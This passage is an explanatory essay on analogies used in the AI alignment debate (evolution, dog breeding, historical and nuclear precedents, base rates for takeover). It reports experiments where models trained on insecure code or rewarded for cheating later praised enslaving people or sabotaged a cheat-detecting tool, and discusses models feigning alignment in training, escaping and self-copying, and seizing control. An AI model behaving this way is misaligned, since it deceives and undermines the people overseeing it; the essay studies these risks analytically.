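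A more basic objection is that natural selection did rather well at aligning humans. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes. It adds that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, there should be traces of some that died out that way, and there are none. By contrast, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that almost nobody values the spread of their genes for its own sake, since almost everyone would refuse to die now in exchange for having their atoms used to spread their genes as effectively as possible.

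Both essays are right, since one is about results so far and the other is about what people would choose if they had the option. Developers have to worry about the second, because a model that has always been helpful might still pursue something else once it has the option.

### What MacAskill and Gillen agree on

In a short review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote that the evolution analogy gives a layperson the gist of training and shows how a system can depart from its training in unfamiliar conditions. But he called it a bad guide to how hard alignment is, because nobody was steering natural selection towards creatures that would pursue reproduction in every new environment, whereas AI developers are trying to do the equivalent. Developers can watch a model in many situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can also shape a single mind in detail, partly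 inspect its workings, and train against a desire to gain power, which natural selection strongly rewarded.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, answered that MacAskill had left out most of the book's argument. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution to show only that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. Its pessimistic conclusion also depends on the premises that some of the complications are hard to spot, some are hard to patch, and others will appear only after an AI has reflected at length on what it wants or has built further AIs. The book acknowledges that the danger would come only from fools if every complication showed up early and had an easy fix.

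Gillen added that MacAskill's list describes the whole process of developing AI, in which people look at results and change their approach, while the analogy covers a single automated training run. Another reader thought this distinction was too fine for a popular book. Gillen then conceded that he couldn't recall a passage on what happens when developers examine a half-trained model and make adjustments.

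Gillen defends the evolution analogy by claiming less for it. He and MacAskill agree that training can produce unintended goals. They disagree about whether developers will notice and correct those goals in time, and natural selection can't provide evidence on that because nobody was supervising it.

### Genes, brains and upbringing

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thinks the analogy compares the wrong things. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he argues that natural selection shaped human values only indirectly. Selection acted on genes, which built a brain with certain innate rewards, and the brain then learned its values from experience. Gradient descent adjusts the AI's own workings directly, much as experience adjusts a person's brain. Pope therefore recommends human learning as the reference class, which means looking at how each person's rewards and upbringing relate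 to their adult values.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) develop the same objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a genome contains far less information than a brain and none of what an organism learns during its life. Natural selection therefore resembles training a procedure that will later train a network, so it should be no surprise if the network turns out oddly. Training the network itself gives much finer control. Their example is a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral and predictably comes to agree. Upbringing may be less reliable than they suggest, since some children leave the religion they were raised in.

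Pope also points out that humans evolved once, in conditions that scientists can only partly reconstruct, while billions of people have grown up and researchers can study them now. He gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about how an AI's goals relate to its training, and evolution about 4%. The other 36% went to sources such as economics, politics and experiments on AI. He described these figures as not very deeply considered, and later said he had shifted a good deal of weight to the experiments.

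The billions of human cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because people have very similar brains and none of them has become vastly more capable than everyone else. Pope thinks that a person who loves dogs would not wipe them out after gaining enormous power, though he admits that the outcome would depend on the person and that many people would ruin themselves by recklessly altering their own minds. He also doesn't claim that human learning makes alignment easy. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it also killed a relative, so they have acquired values that differ from the rewards that trained them. A similar process would help AI developers only if the AI acquired the values they wanted.

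Pope's most original objection is that natural selection could not have made early humans value genetic fitness. None of them could value it without a concept of it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. AI models, by contrast, can explain what human welfare is. One critic replied that early humans did understand what grandchildren were. A strong desire to have as many as possible would have helped spread their genes, yet few people organise their lives around that goal. An AI could likewise understand human welfare without caring about it. Still, developers can reward a model for acting on a concept it already has, which natural selection could not do with genetic fitness.

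Some pessimists expect AI abilities to leap ahead of alignment, as human abilities leapt ahead in the last few thousand years. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on their knowledge. Before that, each generation learned a great deal, but nearly all of its learning died with it. AI training doesn't discard its progress this way, so it has no similar waste whose removal could cause a leap. This weakens one reason to expect a leap but leaves others, such as AI systems taking over AI research.

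### The barn

Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the argument doesn't need evolution. He cites a passage from the book's online material about an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might care about red barns, or it might equally like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Most likely it would have a mixture of such drives. They all lead to a red barn during training, but they would lead to different behaviour in a much more intelligent AI.

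Harms also defends the comparison with evolution against the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had asked what in an AI corresponds to the human liking for sex. Harms lists habits that go with good results in training but would make poor ultimate goals, such as being polite, getting users to press "like" and telling people what they want to hear. The blogger had also argued that natural selection never favoured creatures with an explicit belief in the value of fitness. Harms replies that training by reward also responds to behaviour rather than beliefs.

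Harms concedes that intelligent designers who can check, anticipate and adapt make an important difference, but he doubts that they will anticipate enough. For example, a human mind copied into a computer might edit itself until it only wants to work as an accountant. Practically nothing in a model's training prepares it to treat such a being properly, just as nothing in human prehistory prepared people for condoms. In addition, developers can punish only behaviour that appears in training, so they cannot train a model to decline to seize power if training never gives it a realistic opportunity to do so.

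The barn example is the better argument because it relies not on a single historical case but on the claim that good behaviour in training doesn't reveal which motive produced it. But it doesn't show how often training produces the wrong motive. A critic can answer that developers should also have the AI paint a fence, a boat and a blue barn, which would rule out many of the possible motives.

### What breeders got

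In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed animal breeding as a closer comparison to AI development than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape AI systems. He imagined people breeding other people to be friendly and to accept correction. He thought people bred this way would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour that humans show now. If the smartest of the friendly ones kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might keep working until far beyond present human abilities.

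*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* examines the domestication of dogs. Over some ten thousand years with people, dogs have developed smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormone than wolves, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked, and most of those that do descend from animals bred for aggression. The essay argues that gradient descent should work even better than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation while gradient descent adjusts every weight after each batch of examples. It offers less assurance about a superintelligent dog, which might love its owners and still replace them with artificial ones that played with it more.

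Breeding has also failed at times. Pug breeders, for example, wanted flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, mentions two more failures. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae instead of insects that bred less. Farmers who selected the hens that laid most in a shared coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist answers that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought about what they are selecting for. That is true in hindsight, but the experimenters and farmers knew their animals well.

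The choice between natural selection and breeding reverses the conclusion while everything known about AI stays the same. Selection for reproduction produced people who avoid having children, so selection for helpfulness should produce AI systems that stop helping. Selection for tameness produced tame dogs, so selection for helpfulness should produce helpful AI. To choose between them, one has to ask which features produced each result and whether AI training has them:

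| | Natural selection | Animal breeding | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone choose the traits? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can different motives produce the same behaviour? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the creature understand the selection criterion? | Not until the last two centuries | No | Often |
| Do new options appear after selection? | Yes, a great many | Few | Yes, if the AI becomes much more capable |
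| Does selection keep pace with ability? | No, culture was much faster | Yes | Yes, while developers can judge the results |
| Which side is more capable? | Nobody is selecting | The breeder | The developer at first, the AI later |

The evolution argument depends on three of these features. Different motives must be able to produce the same behaviour, new options must later make those motives produce different behaviour, and correction must come too slowly. AI training certainly has the first feature, and it will have the second if anyone builds a superintelligence. The disagreement is mostly about correction. Christiano argues that developers will keep training AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so it never has to make one huge jump from its training to the world.

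Breeding is therefore the better precedent for training today's models, since in both cases someone chooses the traits, sees the results and tries again. The analogy weakens as an AI's abilities approach and pass those of its developers, because dogs don't understand the breeding programme or behave well in order to be selected. Christiano himself shares Hubinger's worry that a capable AI might behave well in training regardless of what it wanted. The table's third row thus supports both sides, because an AI that understands what its developers want can adopt their aim, as Pope hopes, or pretend to share it.

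### Experiments on trained models

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares use analogies instead of evidence. In the book's main chapter on the subject, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words on an imaginary company with an AI called Mink, and effectively no research on real models. The book's online appendix does list six kinds of real misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human failings and so count against the claim that AI systems have alien drives.

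The complaint about the chapter is fair, but the reply to the appendix is weaker, because a motive can be dangerous without being alien. As one reader said, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be a disaster too. One part of the theory is easy to test, although Barnett and colleagues also call the theory unfalsifiable. If training can instil goals that nobody intended, rewarding a model for one behaviour should sometimes change how it behaves in quite different situations. Two experiments from 2025 tested this prediction.

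In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of these questions, but the retrained model did about 20% of the time, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave people. The researchers also trained a copy on the same flawed code, but in this version the user had asked for insecure code for a security class. That copy showed no comparable effect. The first retrained model had apparently learned something about the character of an assistant who would secretly write bad code, and applied it elsewhere.

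*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) came closer to ordinary training. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing real programming tasks on which those cheats worked. As they expected, it learned to cheat. But when they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time, though nobody had rewarded sabotage. After standard safety training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked much better. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

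These results show that training can have unintended effects on goals, so the sucralose example is no longer needed as evidence for that. They also give pessimists a clear example of a fix that works only in the situations people check. Optimists can point out that researchers found both problems, worked out a likely cause and, in the Anthropic case, found an easy remedy. Both teams also deliberately made a problem likely, one by using bad examples and the other by using known cheats, so the 20% and 12% figures are not estimates of how often normal training goes wrong.

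The experiments also count against Pope's preferred precedent, human learning. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* observes that a few recent rewards don't usually change people's personalities so wildly. A programmer who writes careless code for a month doesn't start recommending that humanity be enslaved. Human learning may be closer to AI training than evolution is, but a forecaster who relied on it would have missed this result. The essay concludes that no analogy can replace studying how trained models behave.

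Human evolution has one advantage over laboratory experiments as evidence about AI, because it is the only case in which a selected creature later became vastly more capable than it had been during selection. The experiments used models whose answers people could still read and judge. Forecasts about systems too capable for people to judge this way must rely on either the single human case, with all the differences in the table, or extrapolation from weaker models.

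### The animals that people displaced

The displaced-species argument doesn't depend on how AI acquires its goals. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and advanced AI, sets out the argument. Intelligence lets people dominate stronger and faster species. The human brain is a product of evolution with limited speed and memory, so something could surpass it. If whatever surpassed it had a human-like desire for domination and resources, people would have reason to fear it.

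The argument requires an AI that wants things which use up what people live on, and that doesn't care enough about people to leave them a share. The AI doesn't have to want domination. Farmers who drained a marsh to grow wheat had nothing against the frogs. Many large animals died out after people reached their continents, and people mostly wanted food and land. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a superintelligence to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing other aims. The arrival of humans can't show that an AI would have such wants and so little care for people, so support for that premise has to come from the evolution argument, animal breeding or experiments.

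Evolution might also shape AI systems if they came to compete as animals do. The essay *The selfish machine* explains that natural selection comes in degrees. Clear cases involve faithful copying and gradual changes in fitness, while computer viruses are a marginal case, since the most infectious survive but often don't mutate. A company that decides which of its models to release is more like a breeder than like nature. AI agents that escaped, copied themselves with small changes and competed for computers would be much closer to wild animals, and the copies that were best at spreading would multiply regardless of what their developers had wanted.

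Christiano's position shows that the two biological arguments are independent. He considers natural selection a weak analogy for training, but he sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of the future if extremely powerful unaligned AI systems were running on a server farm. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Resources for Chapter 6*, on their book's website, similarly call it "a dicey affair" to try to counter or contain a superintelligence. Some forecasters begin with the species precedent when they estimate the risk from AI, and it matters which step they apply it to. In an invented example, there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence has goals that conflict badly with human needs and an 80% chance that people lose control if it does, so the risk is 24%. A reader who lowers the 30% to 10% because of the history of dogs leaves the 80% unchanged and gets a risk of 8%. Using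 the fate of other species as evidence for both numbers would wrongly count it twice.

Barnett and colleagues object, as Collier does, that gradual progress would leave time to correct faults. They expect AI systems to pass through a stage when, like Microsoft, they are too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but not powerful enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a version of this objection with a story about captive dragons that would turn on their keepers once mature, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reasonably reply that there is no data on dragons to support the story.

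The data on people doesn't clearly favour either side. Human power over other animals also grew gradually, over tens of thousands of years, and the slow pace didn't prevent the extinction of the mammoths. But unlike mammoths, people can notice the growing power of AI, discuss it and act to change the goals of AI systems, provided that faults are visible in systems of intermediate capability.

When humans arrived, other species could not shape them the way people can shape AI. Breeders do shape animals, but they are the more capable species. With superintelligence, the less capable side would do the shaping, and biology has no example of that. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects dogs bred for both loyalty and intelligence to stay friendly even after overtaking people, but would still rather leave the world to another generation of humans than to a new dominant species.

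## How people choose the precedents they argue from

Anyone who argues about alignment could cite natural selection, dog breeding, boilers or the *Sultana*, but most people rely on one or two of them. Experiments on memory and the records of past governments suggest that people rarely choose a precedent by comparing many candidates and keeping the closest match. If they did, their choice would itself be some evidence that the case fits.

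### The general and the tumour

In 1980 the psychologists Gick and Holyoak published experiments built around a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would affect neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. In the first experiment, the researchers told students to use the story as a hint. All ten who had read it thought of aiming rays at the patient from several directions at once, and none of the ten who had read no story did. Other students read versions with a different ending. Of the ten who read that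 the general found an open road, seven suggested sending the rays through an open passage such as the oesophagus. Of the ten who read that he dug a tunnel, eight suggested an operation to clear a path. The patient's problem was the same each time, but the students' advice followed the precedent they were given.

Outside a laboratory, people usually have to think of the precedent themselves. Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorise three stories for what looked like a memory test, with the general's story in the middle. After a short break, the students tried the ray problem. Of the twelve who were told that one of the stories might help, eleven solved it. Of the fifteen who got no hint, three solved it, and two of those three said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups recalled about 33 of the 43 details in the general's story, so most of the students without a hint knew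 a precedent that would have solved the problem but didn't think of it.

Students did better when the general's story was the only one they had read. About four in ten then solved the problem without a hint, and about three quarters had solved it after getting one. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and found that people without a hint did no better than people who had never read the story. In Christensen and Schunn's (2005) experiment, however, people who had got stuck on a puzzle and later came across a similar one often used it to work on the first without prompting. Gick and Holyoak had also tried giving students ten minutes with the ray problem before the story, but it made no difference.

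These experiments suggest that a precedent's absence from the alignment debate is poor evidence that it doesn't fit, because even people who know the case well may never have connected it with AI. But the students had only minutes, whereas people have argued about alignment for years, and their opponents are eager to point out cases they missed. Overlooked precedents are therefore probably a bigger problem in one person's essay than in the debate as a whole.

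People can also carry over a bad idea from one problem to the next. In another experiment, students devised their own plans for the general before seeing the ray problem. Of the 24 who would have sent small groups down a single road one after another, ten later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading out the treatment doesn't help, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students may not have believed it would work, since the researchers had asked for every suggestion, including ones the students later rejected.

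### Boxcars and small boats

People often miss useful similarities between cases, and they also respond to irrelevant ones. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students of politics what the United States should do about an imaginary crisis in which a totalitarian country was threatening a small democratic neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These details had no bearing on whether intervention would work. But students who read the version that echoed the Second World War recommended a more forceful response, although they did not rate the crisis as any more similar to that war than the other students did.

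The effect seems to be weaker for real events. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four studies with 1,282 participants in total. In the first two, participants read that either the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich in 1938 had helped to cause the Second World War. They then read an invented newspaper article describing American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either tough or conciliatory. If they applied the lesson, those who had read about Munich should have expected conciliation to turn out badly, and those who had read about Versailles should have expected toughness to turn out badly.

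Across the four studies, the average effect on predictions was tiny and could easily have been due to chance. The effect was clearer among people who knew less about the current situation, but still small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. In one study, which compared Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State with American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998, the lesson did affect predictions, and the researchers found no sign that it had less effect on people who thought the comparison was poor.

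Superintelligence may resemble Gilovich's imaginary crisis more than the Iran negotiations, because nobody can know much about a system that doesn't exist. If ignorance makes people rely on whatever history they have just heard, even specialists who know a great deal about current models could do so when they argue about superintelligence. This extrapolates from students and online volunteers, none of whom answered questions about AI.

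Historical comparisons also help to persuade an audience. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) described foreign policy decisions to 4,444 Americans in three survey experiments. The share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was, on average, 7.4 percentage points higher when he justified his decision with a historical analogy than when he gave no analogy. Analogies worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications such as expert advice.

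### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Governments have argued from precedents with far more at stake. In July 1950 President Truman told Congress that the 1930s had taught free nations to meet aggression firmly, and asked it to support sending troops to defend South Korea. Fifteen years later, when President Johnson's advisers were deciding whether to fight in Vietnam, Korea had itself become a precedent. It had two main rivals:

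| Precedent | What had happened | Lesson for Vietnam | A difference that critics could name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Britain and France gave way to Hitler, and war followed anyway | Resist early, or fight a bigger war later | North Vietnam was not a great power trying to conquer a continent |
| Korea, 1950–53 | American troops saved the South, but China entered the war when they advanced far into the North | Send troops, but don't provoke China | The war in Korea began with an open invasion by a regular army |
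| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Vietnamese communists captured a French garrison, and France gave up the war | A Western army can lose here | France was fighting to keep a colony |

Declassified documents and interviews with senior officials show that President Johnson's advisers used historical precedents in private as well as in speeches when they debated Vietnam (Khong, 1992, *Analogies at War*). This suggests that they were not using history only to sell a decision they had already made. At a White House meeting in July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared hesitation over Vietnam to the inaction at Munich.

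Khong also asked whether the precedents could explain Johnson's choice among options that ranged from withdrawal to a much heavier attack on the North. Johnson chose gradual bombing and then ground troops. Munich could justify almost any forceful response, so it explains little about why he chose this one. Korea explains more, because it gave officials a reason to think that American troops could succeed and a reason to reject the heaviest attacks, which might have brought China in again. Khong concluded that analogies had helped leaders work out what to do, as well as defend it afterwards.

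The test is a good one, but it can't fully separate precedents that guided a decision from those used to justify it. Officials have to persuade each other too, so a precedent in the minutes of a secret meeting may still have been cited to win colleagues over. They also had reasons to fear China that did not depend on Korea, since China bordered North Vietnam and had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964.

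The advisers also criticised one another's precedents. In October 1964 George Ball, an under secretary of state who opposed the war, wrote a long memorandum on how Vietnam differed from Korea, where the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to defend and an obvious invasion to repel. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote one on how the American position differed from that of France, which had been a colonial power with a bitterly divided public. Both named real differences, and each had examined the precedent that counted against his own view.

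Psychologists have produced the same lopsided scrutiny in an experiment. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing and saw more faults in the other study. Someone who looks for disanalogies only in the other side's precedents can therefore assess each one carefully and accurately and still end up with a biased set of precedents.

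### Likenesses and differences

According to Blair and colleagues, the historian Ernest May had concluded by 1973 that policymakers tend to seize on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it applies. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later taught officials a remedy, which they published in *Thinking in Time* (1986). An official first separates what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is only presumed. The official then writes down how the situation resembles the precedent and how it differs before discussing what to do.

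One of their cases was the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, officials remembered the 1918 pandemic, which had killed around half a million Americans, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. About 40 million people had received it by then. A list of differences from 1918 would have included that antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that often follows flu, and that nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base. Neither difference proved that the country was safe, but both were reasons to prepare the vaccine and wait before using it.

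The first step of the method, separating what is known from what is unclear and what is presumed, is the more revealing one for alignment. Some current models are known to be able to recognise a test, but it is unclear how much this distorts the results. Anyone who says that people would survive a superintelligence's first serious failure, or that they wouldn't, is presuming it. Writing this down would show people who argue from bridges or space probes which presumption they are relying on.

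Neustadt and May's lists can test a precedent only after somebody has thought of it. In 2000, Leigh Thompson, Dedre Gentner and Jeffrey Loewenstein reported a way to make useful cases easier to recall. They gave management students two short cases in which negotiators settled a disagreement about the future with a contingent contract, a deal whose terms depend on what later happens. Some students wrote advice for each case separately, while others compared the two and described the principle they shared. In a later face-to-face negotiation, the students who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use such a contract. None of the students who wrote separate advice had mentioned the parallel, although both cases were on the same page.

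Comparison can also help people search their memories. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues found in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people who compared two examples of a negotiation were better able to recall matching cases from their own lives. Comparing the *Sultana* with OceanGate's *Titan*, for example, shows that in both cases the people in charge knew of a specific weakness and went ahead because waiting was costly. That description may bring to mind the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 after engineers had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. However, all three cases are disasters because the search began with two disasters. To learn how often such warnings come true, one would also need to count the launches and voyages that went ahead despite a warning and ended safely, and few people remember those.

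### Forty-three papers on the bomb

Writers on AI policy often turn to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language texts that mentioned AI together with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then followed up their references. She kept works mainly about AI risk or governance that explicitly drew on the nuclear case. She excluded those that engaged too little with nuclear history, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI.

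The writers Hatz reviewed use the nuclear comparison to study the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Earlier papers tended to concentrate on the 1940s, when physicists knew that a bomb might be possible but nobody had built one, while more recent ones more often look at later treaties and inspections. Hatz suggests that, because AI develops so fast, the most relevant comparison may change before researchers have finished studying the last one.

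Writers can draw different lessons from the same precedent. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. At least two readings fit this history. Boudreaux and colleagues take it as a warning that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe stress instead that great powers seriously discussed giving up control of the technology at all, which suggests that a crisis can make radical proposals possible.

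One paper in the review, by Toby Ord, examines how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, the important ideas behind advanced AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. With rivals that close, a developer who put off safety research until just before building a very powerful system would have little time to do it. Ord's precedent concerns the behaviour of spies and competitors, which has probably changed less since the 1940s than technology has, so it doesn't depend on AI being like a bomb.

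Writers who use the nuclear analogy admit its limits. AI is mostly software, which inspectors can't detect or count as they can nuclear material. Private companies lead its development, and no event has produced the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. Advanced chips, which many proposals treat as the counterpart of uranium, are harder to find because they aren't radioactive. Nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to a company releasing a trained model for anyone to copy. Several authors point out that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check how it would have gone under other policies.

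Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful despite these differences. It supplies concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into a proposal that states should deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The comparison also shows what is unlikely to work and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. She is right that none of these uses requires a close match. But a forecast does, so anyone using nuclear history to estimate the odds of controlling a superintelligence would have to account for every difference on the list.

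Hatz's selection rule also means that her sample can show only how people who found the analogy useful have used it. A historian who concluded that the nuclear case offers no lessons for AI policy would probably have made no recommendations, and so would not be among the 43. Hatz discusses such critics elsewhere in the review.

### Fifty-five names for AI

People often choose a precedent without noticing, through the word they use for AI. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons and noted what each draws to a policymaker's attention. Calling AI a product makes product safety law seem to cover it, although that law may miss risks that arise during development. Someone who describes AI as a tool will worry that it is unreliable, while someone who describes it as an optimisation process will worry that it is pursuing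 the wrong target. Holden Karnofsky's comparison of AI with Google Maps follows naturally from describing AI as a tool, and would be unlikely to occur to someone who saw it as an optimisation process.

Such labels can affect people's judgements without determining them. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" mostly recommended tougher policing. Those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to remedies modelled on public health, though a smaller majority still preferred policing. The popular labels also change quickly. According to Making Science Public (2025), a blog on the language of science, most metaphors for AI in an August 2024 catalogue emphasised wonder and usefulness, as "oracle" and "digital assistant" do, but this had changed by late 2025.

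Maas holds that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable for a lawyer deciding which rules should cover a chatbot, but a precedent offered as a forecast can be wrong. If people expect superintelligence to become safe as aircraft did, they could turn out to be mistaken, even if the comparison was useful to regulators.

### Motives and merits

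People in the alignment debate have many reasons to prefer some precedents over others. AI companies profit if the public compares AI to aviation, and critics who have predicted disaster for years would look foolish if alignment turned out to be as manageable as bridge-building. People also know the history of their own fields, so it is unsurprising that Robin Hanson, an economist, argued from jumps in economic growth. Ghilani and colleagues cite research from outside the AI debate in which people's support for military intervention was correlated with whether they thought the Second World War or Vietnam was the better comparison. We can't tell from this correlation whether the precedent shaped people's opinions or their opinions led them to choose the precedent.

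Suppose an executive whose company is about to release a model points to the safety record of airlines. Her interest in the release may explain why she chose airlines and not the *Titan*, so a listener should learn very little from the fact that her example turned out well, as the arithmetic of hand-picked cases showed. But her motives don't affect whether aircraft resemble AI in the ways that matter. Similarly, Bundy had an obvious reason to dismiss the comparison with Dien Bien Phu, but France really had been a colonial power.

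None of the experiments involved people arguing about alignment, so we can only guess how much motive affects their choice of precedents. Someone could adapt Khong's test to find out. Much of the debate is public and has recorded dates, and some participants have changed their minds, including Adrià Garriga-Alonso and David Dalrymple, who both became more optimistic around the turn of 2026. If such people usually started citing new precedents before they changed their estimates, the precedents may have helped change their minds. If they started only afterwards, the precedents were more likely justifications, though the people citing them could still be right about alignment.

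## Base rates counted from the historical record

Someone who argues from a single precedent can pick one that suits their conclusion. Counting every case that fits a rule, such as "every invention that might once have seemed able to kill everyone", leaves less room for this because it brings in cases that suit neither side. But someone still has to judge what belongs in the class and what makes up a single case. In the few counts people have made for AI, those decisions could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

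### Six classes for one risk

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff looked for classes of past events that the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might belong to. He wanted a prior, a starting probability that people could revise using arguments about how AI works. He estimated the chance that such an AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. He called the second outcome takeover, although it includes harmless cases, such as an AI that runs much of the economy on people's behalf.

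| Class | What he counted | Extinction within 50 years: range and weighted mean | Control within 50 years: weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | Animals that died out after people or invasive mammals arrived | 0–67%, mean 6.7% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, supernovae, engineered diseases and others | 0–0.06%, mean 0.005% | – |
| Past inventions | Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3%, mean 3.9% | 14% (chance of transforming the world) |
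| Organisations | Spending, assets and staff of governments and companies | – | 20% |
| Existing AI systems | Recorded incidents; tasks that AI could automate | 0–0.1%, mean 0.07% | 31% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | Nearly 0–59%, mean 2.3% (serious defects, not extinctions) | – |

The species class produced the highest figures for extinction. After humans spread around the world, about half of all large animal species died out, as did about two thirds of large animal genera (the broader groups that species belong to). But other intelligent animals have done nothing similar, so Freitas-Groff also averaged the human record over all eight great ape species, which cuts 50% to about 6%, and over some 450 primate species, which cuts it to 0.1%. The right divisor depends on whether a superintelligence would resemble humans or a typical intelligent animal. Anyone who worries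 about superintelligence will choose humans, since no other ape has had the power to decide whether other species survive. Freitas-Groff kept all the versions and added the case of island birds, where each predatory mammal that people introduced raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

Freitas-Groff then had to convert figures from thousands of years of human history into figures for fifty years of AI. He gave half the weight to the assumption that an AI would change the world no faster than people did, which makes the human-based figures roughly zero over fifty years. He gave the other half to the assumption that the damage depends on the amount of computation, in which case an AI would do all of it within fifty years. A reader suggested counting other human species too. Freitas-Groff thought *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one of about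 eighteen, the Neanderthals, which would be about 6%, but he considered the evidence too unclear to use.

His data on large animals also bear on the dispute over gradual progress. In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of large animals died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where people had lived much longer. This gives some support to those who expect gradual progress in AI to leave time for adjustment. But the comparison is far from controlled, since the continents differed in many ways besides how suddenly people arrived.

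The known threats gave a far lower figure, about 1 in 19,000 over fifty years. Freitas-Groff included them for two reasons. The case that AI could kill everyone rests almost entirely on argument, so one can treat AI as another proposed cause of human extinction. Extinction from any cause also requires nearly everyone to die at around the same time, so the figures for other threats indicate roughly how likely extinction is in general. He expects this benchmark to be too low for AI because an AI with goals of its own, unlike an asteroid, might have a reason to kill any survivors.

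He put little trust in the reference classes of organisations, existing AI and products. Governments spend about 44% of American national income, but they consist of people, so it is unclear what anyone has lost to them. For existing AI, he fitted statistical curves to the deaths in a database of incidents and extrapolated to eight billion deaths. Bell-shaped curves gave a chance of zero and a curve that allows for more extreme events gave up to 1 in 10,000 a year, but none of the curves passed a test of fit. Among products, 59% of car models were recalled within fifty years, while the estimated chance of dying from recalled meat was about 2 in ten billion. Both figures describe product defects, which have little to do with an AI that pursues the wrong goals.

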